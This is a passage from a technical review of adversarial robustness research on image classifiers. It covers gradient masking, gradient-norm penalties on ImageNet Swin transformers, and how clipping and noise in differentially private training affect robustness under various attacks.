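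In their measurements of the L2 attack, the cosine between consecutive gradients stayed around 0.8 on the supervised network but fell to about −0.2 on the reward-trained one, so successive steps partly cancelled. The reward-trained network also had higher directional variance, but its ordinary input-gradient variance was lower. This is possible because its gradients during the attack were much shorter, about 0.1 against 0.6, and short gradient vectors can change less even when their direction is less stable. For example, two gradients of length 0.1 with a cosine of −0.2 differ by 0.15, whereas two of length 0.6 with a cosine of 0.8 differ by 0.38.

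To connect the measurements with attack success, Zou and colleagues prove that PGD with step size α can raise the loss in τ steps by at most

α Σₜ ‖gₜ‖₂ + Kα²τ/2

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and K limits how fast the gradient changes. This is the earlier bound applied step by step. It limits the loss only along the path that the attack actually took, so small gradients on a failed path do not rule out a much higher loss elsewhere. It is also loose here. With 250 steps of 0.3 and an average gradient of 0.1, the gradient term alone is 7.5, which is more than enough to change a prediction.

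The indicators were correct as signs that PGD was working poorly, but misleading as measures of robustness, because they were better for a network that was almost as easy to fool as the supervised one. The comparison included too few networks to set a threshold, and it validated the indicators mainly against the L2 attack that failed.

That attack was also weak against ordinary networks. It left an undefended ResNet-18 with 46.1% accuracy at an L2 limit of 7.0. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks, but AutoAttack reduced Ganz and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 to zero accuracy at an L2 limit of only 0.5. Combining reward training with FGSM-based adversarial training did improve accuracy under AutoAttack, to 32.4% compared with 19.6% for the supervised equivalent, but the reward-trained network again had twenty times as many epochs.

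### Structural gradient alignment

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose ranking networks by robustness without attacking them. Their measure, structural gradient alignment, compares the edges in an image with the edges in the network's loss gradient for that image. It is based on the observation that robust networks tend to have image-like gradients. Despite its name, it does not compare gradients at nearby points.

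The method computes one gradient per image and keeps only its signs, optionally setting small entries to zero. It converts the result to greyscale, smooths it, and marks the places where it changes most sharply. It does the same to the image and scores how well the two edge maps match. Discarding the gradient's length makes the score largely independent of the network's confidence. The images need no labels and can come from an unrelated dataset, such as photographs of faces.

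Wang and colleagues compared the score's rankings of 38 models, including image classifiers and vision-language models, with rankings from 50-step PGD. With ten images, the score put 83.7% of pairs in the same order as PGD, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On the classification tasks alone, it averaged about 87%, compared with 81% for CLEVER and 79% for the margin divided by the gradient norm. Its agreement with an AutoAttack ranking of 14 image classifiers was 89% to 90%.

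Randomly shuffling the gradient's entries across pixels lowered average agreement from 83.7% to 62.1%, so the spatial pattern carries much of the information. But in one group of classifiers, agreement was still 88.8% after the shuffle. Twelve of the 13 networks in that group differ mainly in architecture and the strength of their adversarial training, and simpler statistics of the gradient seem to be enough to rank them.

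The method has 4,608 possible settings for smoothing, edge detection and matching. The 83.7% agreement comes from the setting that spreads the models' scores most widely, which can be chosen without knowing how robust the models are. Choosing the setting that best matches the PGD ranking raised agreement to 97.8%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of the method's potential, but with so many settings and as few as five models in a group, a search would find a close match to almost any ranking.

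The choice of models is the main limitation for detecting masking. All but two of the networks or their image encoders were adversarially trained, and the other two were ordinary undefended models. The tests included no network known to mask its gradients, so they do not show whether the score would separate a smooth network from a masked one. PGD and AutoAttack also ordered 97% of the pairs of classifiers the same way, so PGD was not seriously misleading for these networks.

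A score based on signs might catch a failure like that of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' saliency-trained network, whose gradients followed the image's edges only in size. A gradient that has vanished entirely could be harder to catch. It produces a blank edge map, and structural similarity, one of the matching methods, treats two blank patches as a perfect match, so a network with no usable gradient could score well on an image with large plain areas.

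## A gradient-norm penalty on ImageNet transformers

Earlier results gave little reason to expect a gradient-norm penalty to work on large images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with Finlay and Oberman's strongest penalty had 4.1% top-5 accuracy at 8/255. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer with a similar penalty and no adversarial examples. They reported 51.58% robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training.

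### The objective

The training objective is

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225

Here σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values, about 0.225. The software divides pixel values by σ before an image enters the network, so a change of 4/255 in the original image becomes a change of 0.07 in the network's input. By the dual-norm argument, (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁ is then the first-order rise in the loss under an L-infinity attack of size ε. Factoring out the 0.8 leaves L plus 1.5 times that rise, so to first order the network is trained against attacks of 6/255, compared with the 4/255 used in the main test.

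Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a publicly available, undefended Swin-B, the base-sized Swin transformer with about 88 million weights, and trained it for 100 epochs. Starting from a trained network cut the training time on eight graphics cards from about three weeks to one. The adversarially trained network they compared it with started from the same kind of checkpoint and used three PGD steps per batch.

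No attack had altered the training images, but the recipe blends pairs of photographs, or pastes part of one into another, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. It also takes a tenth of the label's weight and spreads it evenly over all 1,000 classes. These soft labels may help to explain why the penalty worked. With an ordinary label, a network can make the penalty almost vanish just by becoming more confident. Softening the label prevents this, because a network that gives the true class a probability of 1 still has an entry of about 0.1 in p − y. The network could still remove the penalty by matching the soft label exactly, but this is difficult with blended images because the proportions change at random. This explanation assumes that the penalty uses the same labels as the loss, and nobody has tested it by training with ordinary labels.

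### Accuracy and cost

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the time needed to train on one batch.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

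At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time per batch, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, much as it had for Finlay and Oberman's networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used a limit of 4/255 throughout, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller limit might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255.

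The penalty takes less time than adversarial training because it needs fewer passes through the network. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Each PGD step adds two more, so three-step adversarial training needs eight. The penalty needs five by their count, which includes the extra work of differentiating the gradient with respect to the weights. If a batch holds about 512 images, as in their recipe, the measured times imply that 100 epochs take roughly five days with the penalty and eight and a half with adversarial training.

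Adversarial training with a single FGSM step would need even less computation, at four passes, but it failed in a long run. Until epoch 43 of 100, the FGSM-trained network was only 0.8 points behind the penalised one under ten-step PGD. It then collapsed, and at epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network did not collapse. Someone using FGSM training could stop the run early, but would have to keep testing the network with a stronger attack to know when.

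Methods that avoid input gradients do not necessarily save more computation. The training procedure in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, only slightly less than three-step adversarial training, and the experiments used inputs of just 784 values.

Increasing the weight on the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 and reducing the weight on the loss from 0.8 to 0.6 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48%. The paper gives this network's clean accuracy as 76.20% in one place and 76.28% in another. Both figures are lower than the clean accuracy of adversarial training, so the network has lost its small advantage there and is now behind on both measures. It also had 30 more epochs of training, because it started from the first penalised network instead of from scratch, so the heavier penalty may not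 account for the whole 0.9-point gain in robust accuracy.

### ReLU against smooth activations

Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this was why their penalty worked where earlier attempts had fallen short. To test this, they made two copies of a ResNet-50 trained with ReLU, replacing ReLU with GELU in one and with SiLU, the basic form of Swish, in the other. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained all three networks for three epochs. They then trained each one for 50 epochs with the penalty and, separately, with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

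| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU in a ResNet-50 added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty but only one under adversarial training. With GELU, the penalised ResNet-50 reached 92% of the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained counterpart, as the Swin-B did. The method therefore does not need a transformer, although the Swin-B was far more robust under both kinds of training.

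Their explanation concerns optimisation. Training with the penalty uses the derivative of ‖∇ₓL‖₁ with respect to the weights, which is a reliable guide only if the loss gradient changes smoothly as the weights change. In a ReLU network the loss gradient jumps, and Taylor's theorem, which justifies small steps along a derivative, does not cover such jumps. Suppose a hidden unit adds 3 to one entry of the loss gradient when it is switched on and nothing when it is off. If the unit's input is −0.01, its contribution is zero, and so is the derivative of that contribution with respect to the unit's bias. The derivative therefore does not show that a slight increase in the bias would raise the penalty. If the next weight update moves the input to 0.01, the contribution jumps from 0 to 3. With GELU, the same move would raise the contribution from about 1.48 to 1.52, and the derivative computed before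 the update would reflect that increase.

The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Training failed completely for the penalised ReLU network, which can happen for more ordinary reasons. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed when the learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step to each weight. They halved the adversarial training recipe's peak learning rate for the Swin-B but kept it for the ResNet-50s. They report no ReLU run with a lower rate or a weaker penalty, so the failure may show only that ReLU needs gentler settings. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did train, though without double backpropagation.

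GELU and SiLU differ from ReLU in more than smoothness. For example, both can produce small negative outputs, which ReLU never does. A softplus with an adjustable bend would give a cleaner test, because sharpening the bend brings it gradually closer to ReLU. If jumps in the gradient harm training, it should get steadily worse as the bend sharpens.

In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with the penalty had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. This architecture usually uses ReLU, but the paper does not specify the activation function for this run. If it was ReLU, the result counts against the paper's own explanation. The experiment still gives the first good indication of how such a penalty performs on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

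### Small gradients in robust and undefended networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues began their case for the penalty by measuring networks that others had trained. They computed the L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, and also averaged it separately over the images on which ten-step PGD failed and those on which it succeeded.

| Network | AutoAttack, % | PGD-10, % | Mean norm, all images | PGD-10 fails | PGD-10 succeeds |
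|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 0.00 | 0.25 | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 34.96 | 39.98 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, undefended | 0.00 | 2.77 | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained | 56.16 | 59.25 | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L, undefended | 0.00 | 2.07 | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 59.56 | 61.33 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

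Adversarial training reduced the mean gradient norm by a factor of 53 in the ResNet-50, 104 in the Swin-B and 71 in the larger Swin-L. In every network, the norm was also smaller on inputs where the PGD attack failed. The researchers took both patterns as evidence that small gradients are associated with robustness.

The first row shows why the second pattern is a poor guide to robustness. PGD-10 failed on 25 of the 10,000 images (0.25%), but AutoAttack fooled the network on all 25. The mean gradient norm on these images was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller than on the other images and hundreds of times smaller than on the images that the adversarially trained networks defended. To first order, an attack at 4/255 could raise the loss on them by at most about 0.002, which should have made them the safest images in the table.

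This looks like gradient masking on a handful of images. A gradient that small usually means the network is extremely confident, so rounding may have corrupted the gradient signs that PGD follows, as it did in the ballot classifiers. The mean of 0.030 is not enough to tell whether this happened, because some of the 25 gradients may have been exactly zero and others only small. Ten steps may also have been too few. Rerunning PGD on these images with a margin-based loss would help distinguish rounding errors from too few steps.

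Vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation for PGD-10's failures on the undefended Swin-B. The attack failed on about 277 images, with a mean gradient norm of 546, about 15 times the average in the adversarially trained version. AutoAttack fooled the network on all of those images too.

Even in the robust networks, the difference between the last two columns partly reflects images that the network misclassified before any attack. The "succeeds" column must include these images, because the averages don't add up otherwise. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, they make up about 57% of that group. The loss gradient tends to be large on such images whether or not the decision boundary is close.

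The penalised Swin-B often has a small gradient on clean images that it misclassifies, while the adversarially trained network nearly always has a large gradient on those it misclassifies. One would expect this from a penalty that acts mainly where the network is wrong or unsure.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also noticed that adversarial training produced many more near-zero derivatives in the green colour channel than the penalty did. They tried to reproduce this pattern by doubling the penalty on green. Clean and robust accuracy both fell by about 0.3 points, so the pattern is probably a by-product of adversarial training rather than a cause of its advantage.

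### Where the penalised network falls behind

A network could satisfy the penalty with a loss that is flat at each training image but steep between them. The penalised Swin-B does not have such a loss, and the undefended one comes closest to it. The spectral norm of the Hessian, which measures how fast the gradient can change in any direction, averaged about a million in the undefended network, 0.79 in the penalised one and 0.75 in the adversarially trained one. The mean L2 norm of the loss gradient was 28.7 in the undefended network and 0.31 in both of the others.

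The penalty removed nearly all of the curvature at the images, even though it does not measure curvature. This may be partly because the blended training images differ in every epoch, so the network has to keep its gradient small over a wide range of inputs. For a smooth network, making the loss more linear may be an easier way to do this than flattening it separately at every image.

The two defended networks look almost identical at the clean image but differ along the path of an attack. For 1,000 validation images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed a straight line from each clean image to an adversarial example found with five PGD steps. Very close to the image, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further out, its curvature rose sharply, and its gradient norm and loss exceeded those of the adversarially trained network. This fits the widening gap in robust accuracy between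 1/255 and 4/255. A form of local-linearity error that uses random changes within 4/255 was also higher on average for the penalised network, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the adversarially trained one, but it varied so much between images that a few of them may dominate both averages.

Applying the penalty at perturbed images rather than clean ones helped only a little. Training for ten more epochs with the penalty at images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. (The starting network appears to be the one with 51.58% in the main results.) When the penalty was applied at PGD examples for one epoch after adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%. These are single runs, and differences this small could be due to chance.

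### The checks for gradient masking

A penalty on the cross-entropy gradient could easily produce a network that resists only attacks on the cross-entropy, and SOAR's networks had already given reason to suspect this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AutoAttack for their main results and worked through Carlini and colleagues' evaluation checklist in an appendix. The table shows the penalised Swin-B's accuracy under different attacks at 4/255.

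| Attack | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| PGD-100 with steps along the raw gradient, not its signs | 65 |
| PGD-100 examples built on the adversarially trained Swin-B | 63.59 |
| PGD-100 | 54 |
| AutoAttack | 51.58 |

White-box PGD lowered accuracy more than the transferred examples did, as expected for a network with usable gradients. AutoAttack, which includes margin-based attacks and Square Attack, lowered it by only another 2.4 points. If following the cross-entropy gradient had missed many adversarial examples, those attacks should have found them and lowered accuracy much further.

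The attacks also seem to have run long enough. Doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 for every AutoAttack component except Square Attack increased the success rate by 0.02 points. An extended version of AutoAttack with two more attacks increased it by 0.08 points. Under PGD, accuracy levelled off smoothly as the number of steps grew.

They then ran PGD-100 at limits up to 32/255. Both defended networks lost accuracy steadily, and the penalised one was always less than 10 points behind the other. Its accuracy stayed above roughly 10% up to about 12/255 (guessing would give 0.1%) and approached zero at the largest limits. An unbounded attack would therefore succeed nearly every time, as it should.

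The curve is less informative about the network's robustness at large perturbation limits, where it relies on PGD because AutoAttack would have taken too long. If the penalised network's loss curves more sharply away from the image, PGD may overestimate its robustness more at 16/255 than it did at 4/255, and the true gap to adversarial training may be wider than the curve shows.

The transfer test would have been harder if its adversarial examples had come from a second penalised Swin-B instead of an adversarially trained one. Networks trained in the same way are more likely to share weaknesses, as the transfer results for JARN showed.

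On adaptive attacks, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues only argue that AutoAttack is diverse enough. This would be a serious omission for a defence with a special layer or randomness at test time, but the penalised Swin-B is an ordinary network. The obvious adaptations are a different loss, more steps and a gradient-free search, and they tried all three. An attack with many random restarts might still lower the figure a little. Given these checks, the 51.58% could be too high by perhaps a few points, but it is very unlikely that masking accounts for most of it.

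### Independent measurements and the best current result

The trained networks are available through RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model library, so other researchers can attack them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) attacked them while selecting networks to compare with human judgements, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent for an adversarially trained Swin-L and for the two networks listed under the 2024 paper's name, which are presumably the penalised ones.

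| Network | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B from the 2024 paper | 79.1 | 55.6 | 53.1 |
| Swin-L from the 2024 paper | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.5 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The 53.1% agrees well with the original 51.58%, since the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. This sample also seems slightly easier than the full validation set, since the adversarially trained Swin-L had scored 59.56% in the 2024 measurements. The agreement confirms the evaluation but not the training, because Reznik and colleagues tested the released weights instead of training a new network.

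In their results, switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for the Swin-B and 3.4 for the Swin-L, compared with 1.1 to 6.0 points for the other 15 networks in the same list. By this test, PGD overestimates the two networks' robustness no more than it does for typical adversarially trained networks. The accuracy of Gomes's masked Feature Scatter network had dropped by 28.5 points.

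On the same images, however, the Swin-L from the 2024 paper was 6.8 points less robust than the adversarially trained Swin-L, a wider gap than the 4.5 points originally reported for the Swin-B. Adversarial training of the Swin-L lasted 300 epochs, but the 2024 paper does not describe its own Swin-L run, so the wider gap may reflect different training budgets.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard and found a mean robust accuracy of 46.69% across its 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255. The penalised Swin-B is above that average. The top network, a Swin-L with an added operator called MeanSparse, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The most recent network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so newer defences may have done better without appearing there.

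The leader's 62.12% may be too high. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features, which can also interfere with the gradients that attacks use. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that used BPDA to get around the operator lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. If the gain also disappeared on ImageNet, the best robust accuracy would be closer to the 59.56% of the underlying Swin-L than to 62.12%.

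## Clipping parameter gradients in private training

Parameter-gradient clipping usually has a different purpose from the penalties in the preceding sections, which aim to improve robustness. Its best-studied use is in private training, where any change in robustness is a side effect. A network can memorise its training data, so an attacker who obtains the trained network may be able to tell whether a particular person's medical scan was in the training set. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is still the standard method of limiting this leakage. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the users of DP-SGD and cites VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy.

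### How DP-SGD works

Differential privacy compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. A training algorithm A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained networks,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + τ

Here β is the privacy budget, which most papers call ε, and τ is a small allowance such as 10⁻⁵. A smaller β means stronger privacy. With β = 2, one person's data can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance τ.

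Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a random batch of b examples and computes the parameter gradient gᵢ of each one separately.
2. The trainer clips each gradient to a norm of at most C.
3. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. The trainer divides the result by b and moves the weights against it, scaled by the learning rate.

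The quantity that replaces the ordinary gradient is therefore

(1/b) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂) + σC·n]

where n is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Clipping ensures that one example can change the sum by at most C, and noise in proportion to C hides that change. The privacy guarantee depends on σ, the batch size and the number of steps, but not on C or the learning rate.

This design makes it hard to study clipping by itself unless σ = 0, because changing C also changes the noise. Suppose σ is 2 and a researcher raises C from 1 to 10. The standard deviation of the noise rises tenfold, from 2 to 20. The contribution of an example whose gradient has norm 5 rises only fivefold, from 1 to 5, and that of an example with norm 0.5 stays at 0.5. If C is so small that it clips every gradient, the whole update is proportional to C, so halving C has the same effect as halving the learning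 rate.

The noise also accumulates. With a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 250, 50 epochs on MNIST take 12,000 steps. At σ = 2 and C = 10, the noise moves each weight by about 0.05 × 20/250 = 0.004 per step. Drift from independent random steps grows with the square root of their number, so each weight would drift by about 0.44 if nothing pulled it back. At σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the drift would be 0.03. A typical starting weight in a layer with 512 inputs is about 0.04, so in the noisier setting the drift could be much larger than the starting weight. Large random weights could make a network more sensitive to its input and inflate its logits until the softmax saturates.

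### First measurements

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared ordinary and private training of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. With σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the privacy budget was below 5. Private training reduced clean accuracy from 99.1% to 96.5%, a gap of 2.6 points. Under FGSM, the gap reached a maximum of 15.4 points at an L-infinity limit of 0.12, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Under 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.1, the ordinary network kept 80.4% accuracy and the private one 60.9%. At a limit of 0.3, both networks had an accuracy of 1% or below.

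The first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary was consistent with the attack results: its mean fell from 1.97 to 1.65 in L2 and from 0.154 to 0.131 in L-infinity. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian was about 100 times larger in the private network, which Tursynbek and colleagues took as a sign of more curved decision boundaries. Some of that difference may only reflect less confident predictions from the private network.

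They also tested both networks on MNIST-C, a set of digits with 31 ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur. Average accuracy was 90.7% with ordinary training and 74.7% with private training. Brightened digits caused the biggest drop, from 96.7% to 27.6%, while shot noise, a kind of random pixel noise, barely widened the gap between the networks. These corruptions are applied without using gradients, so masking cannot explain why the private network was more fragile to several of them.

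The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. Tursynbek and colleagues privately trained only the fully connected layers, on top of convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 70.1%, a gap they considered too wide for a useful comparison under attack. They report that the estimated distances to the decision boundary shrank by 11%. These distances contain an error, because the mean is 0.268 in L-infinity and 0.178 in L2, and the L-infinity norm of a change can never exceed its L2 norm.

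They then tried to test "pure clipping" by varying C while holding the standard deviation of the noise at σ instead of σC. Tighter clipping made the network less robust under FGSM. But the noise was still present, and halving C halved the most that any example could contribute without reducing the noise, so tighter clipping also made the update noisier. When they had raised C in the usual way, with σ fixed and noise of σC, robustness had also fallen. The two results seem to contradict each other if clipping is the cause, but both fit the idea that robustness falls as the noise grows relative to the signal.

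Some settings seemed to improve robustness. With C at 3 or above, accuracy under FGSM stopped falling at large perturbation limits and levelled off at a higher value for larger C. Tursynbek and colleagues suggested that noisy gradients help training to escape poor solutions. But their evidence came from FGSM, a one-step attack, and an attack success rate that stops rising as the limit grows is one of the seven warning signs of gradient masking.

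### When PGD stalls and the boundary attack succeeds

Boenisch and colleagues followed up this result on MNIST with a wider range of attacks. They trained two convolutional networks, a version of LeNet and a custom design, with σ from 0 to 3 and C from 1 to 10. They attacked each network on 1,000 digits it classified correctly, which removes most of the effect of differences in clean accuracy.

The custom network showed the same plateau. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD at a limit of 0.3 stopped making progress after about ten steps and never reached full success, although it did against the ordinary network. By this test, heavy noise and a loose clipping bound appeared to protect the network.

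The boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions, gave the opposite result. The table shows its success rate in per cent at L2 distances of 1 and 2, where higher means a weaker network. It also shows the L2 distance that Carlini-Wagner needed to fool the network on every digit, where higher means a stronger network.

| Training | Custom: distance | Custom: success at 1 | Custom: success at 2 | LeNet: distance | LeNet: success at 1 | LeNet: success at 2 |
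|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1 | 83.2 | 1.21 | 27.5 | 79.4 |
| σ = 0, C = 1 | 1.41 | 19.5 | 65.2 | 1.11 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
| σ = 0, C = 10 | 1.38 | 17.0 | 71.7 | 1.12 | 41.2 | 77.9 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.37 | 21.6 | 70.9 | 1.06 | 38.5 | 75.7 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.45 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 0.83 | 57.2 | 89.3 |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.29 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 0.63 | 65.2 | 94.7 |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.50 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 0.15 | 91.5 | 91.8 |

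With σ = 2 and C = 10, the boundary attack fooled the custom network on 98.3% of digits at distance 1, compared with 19.1% after ordinary training. The boundary attack measures changes by L2 distance and PGD by L-infinity distance, but the difference hardly matters here. An L2 change of length 1 spread evenly over 12 or more pixels also stays within PGD's L-infinity limit of 0.3, so PGD should have been able to find many of these adversarial examples.

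The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the logits, needed a distance of only 0.29 against the same network. PGD used the cross-entropy loss, so it may have failed because the noise inflated the weights enough to saturate the softmax. Softmax saturation also stalled PGD on the ballot classifiers. Running PGD with a margin-based loss would test this explanation, but Boenisch and colleagues did not try it.

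The LeNet results show that noise can reduce robustness without gradient masking. PGD did not plateau on LeNet, and every privately trained version was easier to attack than the ordinary one. With the clipping bound C fixed at 10, the Carlini-Wagner distance fell from 1.12 to 0.83, 0.63 and 0.15 as σ rose from 0 to 3. Keeping C fixed makes the effect of noise clearer than in a comparison that varies C.

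### Clipping without noise

In these experiments, only the runs with σ = 0 show the effect of clipping alone, and their results are mixed. With C = 1, the Carlini-Wagner distance rose from 1.20 to 1.41 in the custom network but fell from 1.21 to 1.11 in LeNet. The boundary attack succeeded more often against the LeNet trained with clipping than against the ordinary one at distance 1, but less often at distance 2.

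The results for the two clipping bounds suggest that clipping may not have caused either change. A bound of 10 should alter training far less than a bound of 1, and on MNIST it probably clips few gradients after the early steps. Yet within each architecture, the distances for C = 1 and C = 10 are almost the same. If a bound of 10 does almost nothing, the difference from ordinary training must have another source, such as random variation between runs or differences between the software used for ordinary and private training. Boenisch and colleagues do not report how often clipping took effect or any repeated runs.

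Relying on single runs is a known problem in this field. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, retested 11 techniques for making private training more accurate. They reproduced the published results of all 11, but only 7 delivered their full claimed improvement on other datasets or architectures. They warn that a lucky run can be mistaken for a real advance because the added noise makes results vary more, and that an epoch of DP-SGD can take 10 to 30 times as long as an ordinary one, which discourages repetition. They did not study adversarial attacks. Training without noise removes one source of randomness, but results still depend on the starting weights and the order of the data, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in distance needs to be confirmed over several runs.

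### Transferred examples and the networks' gradients

Boenisch and colleagues also built PGD examples on each custom network, all with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and tested them on the others. Examples built on the ordinary network fooled private networks more often than examples built on private networks fooled the ordinary one. Examples built on private networks with C = 1 or 3 fooled other private networks even more often. The networks on which PGD had stalled were the most vulnerable to examples built on other networks. PGD could therefore find changes that fooled these networks by following another network's gradients, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

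Repeating the test with Carlini-Wagner examples showed the same trends, though less clearly. The perturbations in these examples vary in size, and one of only 0.29 that fools a fragile network is unlikely to fool a more robust one.

A larger share of the gradients inside the private networks were exactly zero than in the ordinary networks, and in the custom network this share rose with C. The nonzero gradients were often very large. At the first fully connected layer, gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 in the ordinary networks and from −200 to 200 in private versions of the custom network. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that the large gradients explain the private networks' greater vulnerability and that the zeros and numerical instability explain why PGD failed.

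These measurements were taken inside the network rather than at the pixels. An inactive ReLU unit passes back a gradient of zero, so a layer can have many zeros while the loss gradient at the image is still usable. The size of the gradient should not affect L-infinity PGD either, since it uses only the signs. The share of images whose loss gradient is exactly zero would be more informative, as it was for the ballot classifiers.

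### Three networks with deliberate masking

After seeing gradient masking arise by accident, Boenisch and colleagues looked for settings that would cause it while keeping accuracy fairly high. They chose three settings for the custom network, all with σ = 2, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 20,000 steps on each.

| Training | Carlini-Wagner distance | Boundary attack at 1, % | Boundary attack at 2, % |
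|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 50 epochs | 1.20 | 19.1 | 83.2 |
| C = 5, 50 epochs | 1.34 | 95.3 | 99.7 |
| C = 6, 40 epochs | 1.64 | 80.7 | 95.2 |
| C = 7, 20 epochs | 1.82 | 82.7 | 99.8 |

By the Carlini-Wagner distance, all three networks look more robust than the ordinary one. By the boundary attack, all three are far weaker.

Carlini-Wagner's distances are more likely to be averages over the digits than distances for the hardest digit. If so, the attack must have missed closer adversarial examples on the network with C = 5, where its average was 1.34. The boundary attack's results for that network imply an average of at most 1.13, even if the 0.3% of digits that survived at distance 2 needed the largest change possible. If the distances described the hardest digit, the two attacks could agree on this network, since 95% of digits might have an adversarial example within a distance of 1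 and the rest within 1.34. But the ordinary network would then have an adversarial example within 1.20 of every digit, and the boundary attack found none for 17% of digits even at a distance of 2.

A saturated softmax could explain why the PGD attack stalled, but not this failure. In these three networks, most of the internal gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. The slope of the margin may therefore have changed abruptly whenever a unit switched on or off, giving the attack poor directions to follow. In the network with C = 7, the attack turned several digits completely black. The boundary attack changed the prediction on 82.7% of digits with a change of length 1 or less, so erasing the digit was not generally the only way to change the prediction.

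Ranking the networks by Carlini-Wagner distance alone would have put them in the wrong order. The accompanying transfer test is less convincing because, although Carlini-Wagner examples transferred more easily between these three networks than between the earlier ones, their perturbations were also larger, which makes transfer easier on any network.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) mistakenly cites results from these networks as a rise from 19% to 95% in the success of membership inference attacks ("MIA"), which reveal who was in the training data. The figures are the boundary attack's success rates, 19% on the ordinary network and 95% on the masked network with C = 5. That setting was chosen to produce masking and is not typical of private training.

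### The case for robust private training

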